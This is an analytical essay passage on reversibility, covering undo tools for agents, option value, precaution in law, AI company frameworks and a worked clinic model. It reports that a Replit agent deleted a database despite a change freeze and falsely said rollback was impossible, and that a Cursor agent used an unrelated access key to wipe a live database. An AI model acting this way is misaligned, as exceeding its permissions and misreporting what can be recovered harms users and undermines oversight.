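An agent that restores a file perfectly can still erase someone else's work. Waghmare and Sufi let an agent edit a file, had a second writer change another paragraph, and then restored the saved original, which removed both the agent's mistake and the second writer's change. A method that compared the versions could remove the agent's edit alone, unless the agent and the second writer had changed the same line. In that case it made no change, so a person would have to decide.

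The right target state is therefore often the file as it would be without the agent's mistake, rather than as it was before. The difference matters most to the second writer, who may not know that anyone is about to undo the agent's change. Restoring the earlier version would pass a check that only compares the file with the original, even if it erased the second writer's work.

Permission matters even when an agent is recovering its own work. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents*, give the example of an agent with two saved versions of a document. A reviewer has approved the older one, and the newer one has failed a check. After a crash, the agent might restore the newer version because it is the latest, then repair it. The final document would be fine, but the agent would have resumed from a version the rules excluded. Zhang and Liu therefore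 separate the ability to restore a state from the authority to continue from it.

The tools on the user's side matter as well. Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs that contained unsaved text in a simple form. Reopening the closed tab brought the text back in the versions of Chromium and Firefox they tested, but not in Safari. An agent that closes a tab has done the same thing in each case, yet whether the user can recover the text depends on the browser. (The setups differed in other ways too, so the browser may not be the only cause.)

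### Searching for an undo before acting

A system can also look for a specific way to undo an action before it lets an agent take it. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) does this with a hand-written map of which tools can reverse which others. For each change an agent proposes, POLAR searches the map for a sequence of steps that would undo it. It puts each step in one of five tiers, from exact reversal to outside side effects that no step can reverse. It also scores each step from 0 to 1 and gives the whole sequence the lowest of those scores. POLAR blocks the action if it finds no complete sequence or if the sequence scores below 0.80.

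If cancelling a booking reliably undoes it but loses 15% of its value in fees, the score is 0.85 and the agent is allowed to book. If the loss is 25%, the score is 0.75 and POLAR blocks the booking.

Scoring a repair by its weakest step makes it easy to see why POLAR blocked an action, but it can make long repairs look too safe. Three steps that each score 0.9 get 0.9 together, but if the scores were independent chances of success, all three would work only about 73% of the time. Kang and colleagues do not present the scores as probabilities, and they describe a sequence of steps as a hypothesis about how to recover, not proof that it would work.

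In tests on simulated customer service, POLAR improved the average task score in only eight of 18 combinations of AI model and industry. It helped four of six models with airline bookings, by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. With shop orders it often lowered scores, in one model's case from 0.455 to 0.213. These scores measure whether the agent completed the customer's task, not how much harm POLAR prevented. The gains might come from blocking more actions in general rather than from searching for a way to undo them.

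POLAR defines reversibility by what the agent's available tools could undo, so its reference agent is close to the one used for the early robots. But a person writes the map in advance, which makes it harder for a faulty agent to convince itself that an unsafe action is safe. The map can still be wrong about who has permission to cancel a booking.

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, seem to oppose the view that recoverability depends on who is doing the recovering. They sort actions into idempotent (by which they mean leaving the world unchanged), reversible, compensable and irreversible. They prove that an agent cannot avoid certain costs when a user changes their instructions after it has acted. They call these costs "properties of the action space, not of the algorithm", so even a better planner could not, for example, unsend an email.

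Zhai and colleagues are right that intelligence alone does not give an agent an undo function it lacks. But an action space is a set of tools, and different agents have different tools. Zhai and colleagues say that the way to reduce the costs is to change the tools, for instance by adding a function that cancels an order. One of their examples of an irreversible action is deleting unique data "without backup", and whether that condition holds depends on whether anyone has a copy. They also count an action as irreversible if making up for it would be too expensive, which depends on who pays. Their result is best read as a claim about agents with the same tools and permissions. Even those agents can differ in whether they know which tools would work.

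### The Replit database

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing Replit's AI coding agent when it deleted a database with records of more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin had ordered a freeze on changes. After the deletion, the agent told him that Replit's rollback function would not work in this case. It also said it had destroyed every version of the database, according to Lemkin's posts reproduced by LatestLY. He tried the rollback anyway, and it worked.

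Lemkin had the means and the authority to restore his data all along. According to The Stack, Replit had already explained in its introductory guide that a rollback reverses database changes. The database was therefore recoverable by Lemkin under the agent-relative definition, since he could find the plan by reading the guide or pressing the button. If he had believed the agent and given up, the loss would have been permanent even though it was reversible.

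The evidence comes mainly from Lemkin's own posts. The Stack notes that he did not publish the full sequence of prompts, and doubts that such a new project counted as "production", meaning a live system that people depend on. It is unclear whether the agent invented its answer or lacked the information. Either way, the agent that caused the damage was a poor judge of whether anyone could repair it. Lemkin told Fortune that he would challenge such a claim next time.

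### The PocketOS database

A 2026 case is better documented, because both the customer and the company that stored its data published accounts. The customer, PocketOS, makes booking management software for car rental firms. In April, an agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had a login problem while working on a test system. It found an access key in an unrelated file and used it to delete the live database, which took about nine seconds.

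The founder, Crane, wrote *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* before the recovery. The agent had described the deletion as irreversible. The ordinary backups seemed to be gone too, because the hosting company, Railway, kept them in the same place as the data. The latest copy Crane could use was three months old. He restored it and spent Saturday helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still had not told him whether it could recover the rest.

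But Railway also kept separate backups off site, in case of fires or hardware failures. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that, according to Railway's chief executive, staff restored the data within 30 minutes of connecting with Crane. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* reports that the data was apparently restored in full.

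| Who might recover the data | What they had | What they could restore |
|---|---|---|
| The AI agent | A key that could delete but offered no undo | Nothing |
| Crane, without Railway | An old backup, payment records, calendars and emails | The database of three months earlier, and parts of what followed |
| Railway | Off-site backups | Apparently everything |

In Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab adds that a customer who deleted the same data through the company's website would have had 48 hours to undo it. The agent instead sent its command directly to Railway's servers by an older route that deleted the data at once. The deletion also made the backups look unavailable on Crane's screen. For most of that weekend, Crane therefore had good reason to think the data was gone, while Railway had the means to restore it.

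If the test had been whether anyone could undo the deletion, it would have counted as reversible, and a rule might have allowed it. The rental firms' staff would still have had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars on Saturday morning. Judging whether Crane could undo it would have had to take into account his chance of getting help from Railway in time, which he did not know.

Later in 2026, another Railway customer lost the contents of a live database to a command run inside it. Assuming from the PocketOS case that Railway could recover this data too, the customer asked for the same rescue in a forum post (docrocket-mad, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*). The reply marked as the solution explained that Railway's safeguards covered the deletion of a whole storage volume, but that Railway could not reverse a command inside a working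 database unless the customer had made backups. It stressed that this was not about willingness to help.

Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to deletions made through the route the agent used. A customer in Crane's position could now reverse such a deletion without waiting for Railway to respond, as long as somebody noticed it within two days.

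## Reversibility as a rule for decisions about AI

Railway's 48-hour delay barely inconveniences a customer who really wants to delete a database, and it can let one who has made a mistake keep it. The delay has option value because it keeps a choice open, and people give something up for this in many parts of life. Sunstein gives the example of investors who buy land with gold under it, although mining it would currently lose money, because the cost of mining may fall. He also suggests that couples would do far more to keep their options open before marrying where divorce is difficult than where it is easy.

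In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher applied this idea to a redwood forest that the authorities could preserve or open to loggers. If the authorities do not yet know how much the forest is worth to people, clearing it also removes their chance to decide later with better information. Arrow and Fisher concluded that the authorities should subtract this loss from the expected benefits of logging. The French economist Claude Henry made a similar argument in the same year.

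Fisher later gave three conditions, which Sunstein quotes, for assigning reversible alternatives some extra value, called option value. Future costs and benefits must be uncertain, time must be likely to reduce the uncertainty, and at least one alternative must be irreversible.

### Adopt now or wait a year

The argument also works when a change is expensive to reverse rather than impossible. Suppose a health authority is considering an AI system to manage a rural clinic's patient records. The system has an 80% chance of working, in which case adopting it now is worth 10, in arbitrary units. If it fails, somebody has to restore the old records system at a cost of c.

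The authority could instead wait a year and learn from other clinics whether the system works. If it does, adopting it then is worth 8, because the clinic has missed a year of benefits. If it does not, the authority never adopts it and loses nothing. The expected values are

adopt now: 0.8 × 10 − 0.2c = 8 − 0.2c

wait: 0.8 × 8 = 6.4.

Adopting now is better than waiting if c is below 8. The authority should therefore adopt if c is 5, which makes adopting worth 7.0, but wait if c is 12, which makes it worth only 5.6.

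An authority that compared adopting now with never adopting would go ahead in both cases, since 5.6 is greater than zero, but it would overlook what it could gain by waiting. Waiting a year forgoes 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 in expected benefits and avoids 0.2c, the expected cost of reversing a failure.

Waiting saves something only if the authority learns whether the system works. If there is a 50% chance of learning this during the year, and the authority adopts the system anyway when it learns nothing, waiting saves only 0.1c. Adopting now is then better for any c below 16, so even an authority with c = 12 should adopt now.

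The authority must also be willing to reverse a failure. The US National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to describe a project's environmental effects before they commit to it. In a 1989 case that Sunstein discusses, Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge, explained that a court might halt a project when an agency has skipped this step because officials are less likely to tear down something nearly finished than something they have barely started. A study that arrives late may therefore change nothing.

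A health authority that has retrained its staff and announced a success may behave in the same way. Suppose that after a failure, restoring the clinic's old system would mean a loss of 5 units, and leaving the failed system in place would mean a loss of 30. If the authority would restore the old system only 70% of the time, the expected loss from a failure is 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 30 = 12.5 units. The authority should therefore wait, even though it *can* reverse the change with little loss.

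Who bears the cost of reversal also matters. If restoring the old system costs the authority 5 and costs the clinic's patients another 7 in missed appointments and repeated tests, the full cost is 12. An authority that counts only its own cost will adopt the new system too early.

### The precautionary principle

Many environmental laws and treaties give special weight to irreversible harm through the *precautionary principle*, the idea that people should sometimes act against a danger before they are sure of it. Under the Rio Declaration of 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage". The UN climate convention has a similar passage, and San Francisco has adopted a version that also covers people's health.

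Sunstein thinks a principle of this kind can be sensible, but that irreversibility alone doesn't justify precautions. Losing a wisdom tooth is irreversible, and so might be a minuscule change in the global temperature, but neither calls for expensive measures. The change also has to cause fairly large harm.

None of these passages specifies who would have to be unable to reverse the damage, so a government that applies the principle has to decide this itself, perhaps without noticing.

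### The EU's list of high-risk uses

Similar gaps appear in rules about AI. The European Union lists the uses of AI that it treats as high-risk, and the rules for them are due to apply from 2 December 2027. *Article 7* of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission add a use within certain areas if that use threatens health, safety or fundamental rights at least as much as the uses already listed. Among other things, the Commission must consider how easily people could correct or reverse the outcome, "taking into account the technical solutions available".

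The clause does not specify who must have access to those solutions. Suppose an AI system wrongly stops a man's disability benefit. The agency that runs the system can restore the payments with a few keystrokes, but the man has to appeal and may lose his flat while he waits.

The rest of the clause largely avoids the problem. Outcomes that harm health, safety or fundamental rights do not count as easily reversible, whatever solutions exist. Since a use can be added to the list only if it threatens one of those three things, easy reversal can hardly ever be a reason to leave it off. This protects the man whose benefit stopped but removes a useful distinction. The clause treats a wrongful refusal that a clerk corrects the same afternoon as not easily reversible, just like one that takes two years of appeals to correct, although the Commission can still consider the difference when it assesses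 how severe the harm is.

Other criteria in the EU AI Act come closer to specifying who would do the recovering. The Commission must consider whether the people affected can realistically opt out, and whether their age, knowledge or economic circumstances put them in a weak position relative to the organisation using the system. It must also consider what redress existing law provides, excluding claims for damages. Excluding damages makes sense if the aim is recovery, because they usually compensate people for a loss without reversing it.

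### What AI companies count as irreversible

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists five criteria for deciding which dangerous abilities of its models to track most closely. The possible harm must be plausible, measurable, new and severe. Severe harm kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The harm must also be "instantaneous or irremediable", meaning that people feel it immediately or that it is inevitable because of "a lack of feasible measures to remediate".

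The framework does not specify for whom the measures must be feasible. A harm that builds up slowly fails the fifth criterion if somebody can feasibly remedy it, and far more harms fail if that somebody is the US government than if it is a poor country acting alone. The gradual loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues fear could fail the criterion at every step, because governments could still change course, even if none did.

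The threshold for severity has a similar effect. A cyberattack that cost $5 billion could ruin a small island state but would fall far below the threshold of hundreds of billions. OpenAI notes that its other safety work covers many smaller harms, so the company may still address harms below the threshold.

These criteria may soon change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August, after one of its unreleased models breached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI was still applying the framework on 1 September, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the "critical" level of ability in cybersecurity.

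Anthropic uses humanity as its reference agent, at least for the largest mistakes. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company wants its AI model to behave. It states that humanity does not have to get everything right in the transition to powerful AI, "but we do need to avoid irrecoverable mistakes". Humanity as a whole is a very capable agent, and the sentence sets no deadline for recovery. Read literally, it would allow a disaster that took 500 years to repair, though nothing suggests that Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues would accept one.

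Askell and colleagues set a stricter standard for faults in the model itself. Because training is imperfect, any version of Claude could have harmful values or mistaken views, so they want people to be able to find and correct these faults before they spread. Claude should not undermine that ability, even if it is confident that it is right. Here humans do the recovering, and a faulty model's confidence that it could correct itself does not count. This is similar to not counting a robot's own help when judging how dangerous that robot is.

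### Nuclear waste that later generations can retrieve

A 2016 French law on burying long-lived radioactive waste deep underground is unusually clear about who should be able to reverse a decision. It defines reversibility as the ability of successive generations either to continue building and operating the repository or to reconsider earlier choices and manage the waste differently. The operator must build in stages and be able to take waste packages back out. This must remain possible for at least 100 years, and only parliament can authorise the final closure.

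Most of the people who would do the recovering do not exist yet, which is also true when someone hopes that richer descendants will remove today's carbon dioxide. But the French law also makes the present generation responsible for leaving later generations the means to do it, including tunnels they can enter and containers they can lift. Without this duty, the claim that later generations can reverse the decision would only be a prediction about the resources they will have.

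Keeping the waste retrievable means keeping the repository open, which requires guards, ventilation and trained staff. A prosperous society in 2150 might be glad of the option to reuse the waste or treat it with a better method. A society that had been through a war or a collapse might be much safer with the tunnels already sealed. The decision about when to seal them therefore depends partly on which of these societies the planners have in mind.

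### One clinic and four reference agents

The cost of restoring the rural clinic's old records system also depends on who does it. The costs below are invented, and waiting is worth 6.4 in every row.

| Who would restore the old system | Cost c | Value of adopting now | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clinic, on its own | 12 | 5.6 | Wait |
| The health authority's present staff, without the AI system | 9 | 6.2 | Wait |
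| A software firm that has offered to help | 5 | 7.0 | Adopt |
| The health service in 20 years, with better tools | 2 | 7.6 | Adopt |

The clinic, the AI system and the chance of failure are the same in every case, so the choice of reference agent determines the decision. Using any of the four agents can lead the authority to make the wrong decision.

Reversibility could be judged by what the clinic, the least able party affected, can undo. This protects people who might have to deal with a failure alone. Applied consistently, though, the rule would forbid nearly everything, because almost every change affects somebody who could not undo it. For example, if the clinic's website lists the wrong opening hours, a patient who has never used a computer cannot correct them, even though a receptionist can do so in a minute.

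Caution can also harm the people it is supposed to protect. Sunstein warns that the burden of keeping options open may fall mostly on those least able to bear it. For example, some risks of genetic engineering are irreversible, but poor countries are likely to benefit most from it. Likewise, a rural clinic with few staff may gain more from a good records system than a large city hospital would.

The authority's present staff are a better guide to what would happen if the AI system failed, since they would not need its help. But they may have left by the time it fails. Suppose the system works for six years, the authority lets most of its records clerks go, and the cost of returning to the old system rises from 9 to 20. A test at the time of adoption would have measured the ability of clerks most of whom have since left. The same problem arises when doctors stay in their jobs but lose skills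 by relying on AI.

This standard can also be too strict if the authority leaves out every AI system, not just the one it is judging. A different company's AI might be able to convert the records back in an afternoon. Its help should count if the two systems are unlikely to fail together. That is doubtful if both depend on the same underlying model.

The software firm can do the job cheaply, and it is willing, but it may be busy. If q is the chance that it helps in time and the clinic otherwise has to manage alone, the expected cost is

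5q + 12(1 − q) = 12 − 7q,

which is below 8 only if q is more than about 57%.

Now suppose 40 clinics are considering the same system, and the firm could help ten of them in time. Any one clinic can adopt the system safely if the others do not, because it can count on the firm's help. But a fault in the software would probably hit every clinic at once. If all 40 adopt, each has a 25% chance of getting help, so the expected loss from a failure is 10.25 and adopting is worth 5.95, which makes waiting the better choice.

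Having ten clinics adopt now and 30 wait would be better still. All ten could rely on the firm, so the average value would be (10 × 7.0 + 30 × 6.4)/40 = 6.55. Their experience could also provide the evidence the other 30 are waiting for. A regulator who assessed the clinics one at a time would miss this, because each application would look reversible by itself.

The health service of the future gives the most misleading answer in this case because its low cost covers only restoring the records. It leaves out the 20 years in which doctors might prescribe the wrong drugs from faulty records, and better software in 2046 cannot help a patient killed by a wrong prescription in 2030. A future society is a more suitable reference agent for something like buried waste, which can do little harm in the meantime if people look after it.

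For a rule meant to limit harm from an AI system, the best default seems to be to judge recoverability by what the people affected could do with the help they could count on when the system failed, excluding help from the system itself. The clinic could then count on the software firm's help if only ten clinics were adopting the system, but would have to discount it heavily if all 40 were. An authority could make this judgment more reliable by asking for a signed contract with the firm, or by having staff restore a test copy of the records with the AI switched off.

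One drawback of the default is that somebody has to estimate how reliable the help is, and a company that wants to sell the system has a reason to be optimistic. The default is also no use for a catastrophe that affects everyone, because nobody would be left to help. Ordinary option value still matters in that case, but the authority to take the risk is much harder to justify, since many of the people who would suffer never agreed to it.

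### Irreversible losses on both sides

Sunstein points out that precautions against irreversible harm can cause irreversible losses too. Choosing a better reference agent does not remove this objection to rules against such harm. Efforts to cut fossil fuel use may increase reliance on nuclear power, which has its own irreversible risks. Money that a company spends on cleaner machinery is usually a *sunk cost*, which the company cannot get back. If a court blocks a logging road to protect a forest, it may also stop people from removing diseased trees and let an infection spread.

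In climate policy, the same idea can support opposite conclusions. The judge Richard Posner argued that modest cuts in emissions now would buy an option to slow warming more cheaply later. Other writers thought uncertainty was a reason to invest less for now, because governments and companies could not recover the money if warming turned out to be mild. Fisher concluded that the abstract theory does not settle which view is right.

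Delaying a useful AI system can be irreversible in the same way. If the records system would have prevented ten deaths this year by catching dangerous drug combinations, adopting it next year will not bring those patients back. Askell and colleagues likewise tell Claude that an unhelpful response is never automatically safe. A rule that forbade irreversible harm would therefore forbid both adopting the system and waiting.

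One reply is that people can compare the losses. Sunstein recommends this himself, and thinks the likely damage from climate change is large enough to justify the sunk costs of cutting emissions. He also notes that the US Supreme Court told judges to weigh the harms on each side before halting a project on environmental grounds, instead of presuming that the environmental harm was irreparable. The clinic's calculation already does this by comparing the loss from a year's delay, 1.6, with the expected loss from reversing a failure, 0.2c. If counting the lives that adopting now would save raised the loss from delay to 3, adopting now would be better for any c below 15.

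Comparing losses is harder when they differ in kind. In Sunstein's view, anyone who equates a species or a friendship with a sum of money has misunderstood what people value about it. People still have to make such trade-offs whenever they decide how much to spend on protecting a species. Calling a loss unique does not determine how much they should give up to prevent it.

A second reply is that the losses on the two sides are rarely irreversible in the same way or for the same people. An authority that waits this year can adopt the system next year and lose only one year of benefits. If it adopts the system now and destroys the paper records that the old one relied on, the clinic may suffer every year afterwards. A company that abandons a failed product loses money that it may be able to earn again, while a patient who has taken the wrong drug may have permanent kidney damage. A decision-maker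 can compare the losses by asking who could recover from each one, and when.

This reply is weaker when the effects of waiting cannot be reversed, even though waiting may look cautious. A treatment that arrives a year late may miss a pandemic, and a country that delays building defences may face an attack it can no longer stop. People who worry about lock-in raise a similar problem, since a society that postpones a decision may find that somebody else has made it permanently.

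The third reply is that flexibility may not always be worth having. Sunstein calls the benefit of giving it up *precommitment value*, and uses the example of Ulysses, who had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens' song without steering towards them. Regulators might likewise bind themselves to a rule because they expect lobbyists, or their own short-sightedness, to sway them later. But any such rule can create new problems, including some that would justify a rule in the opposite direction.

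OpenAI's 2025 framework makes such a promise. If a model reaches the critical level in a tracked category, the company is to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a matching standard. This binds the company only weakly, because it can rewrite its own framework, though it also needs some way to correct a mistaken rule. Ulysses had a better arrangement, because his sailors had wax in their ears to block out the Sirens and could untie him once the ship had passed. A company could do something similar by giving the power to lift the halt to an outside regulator that would not profit from the model.
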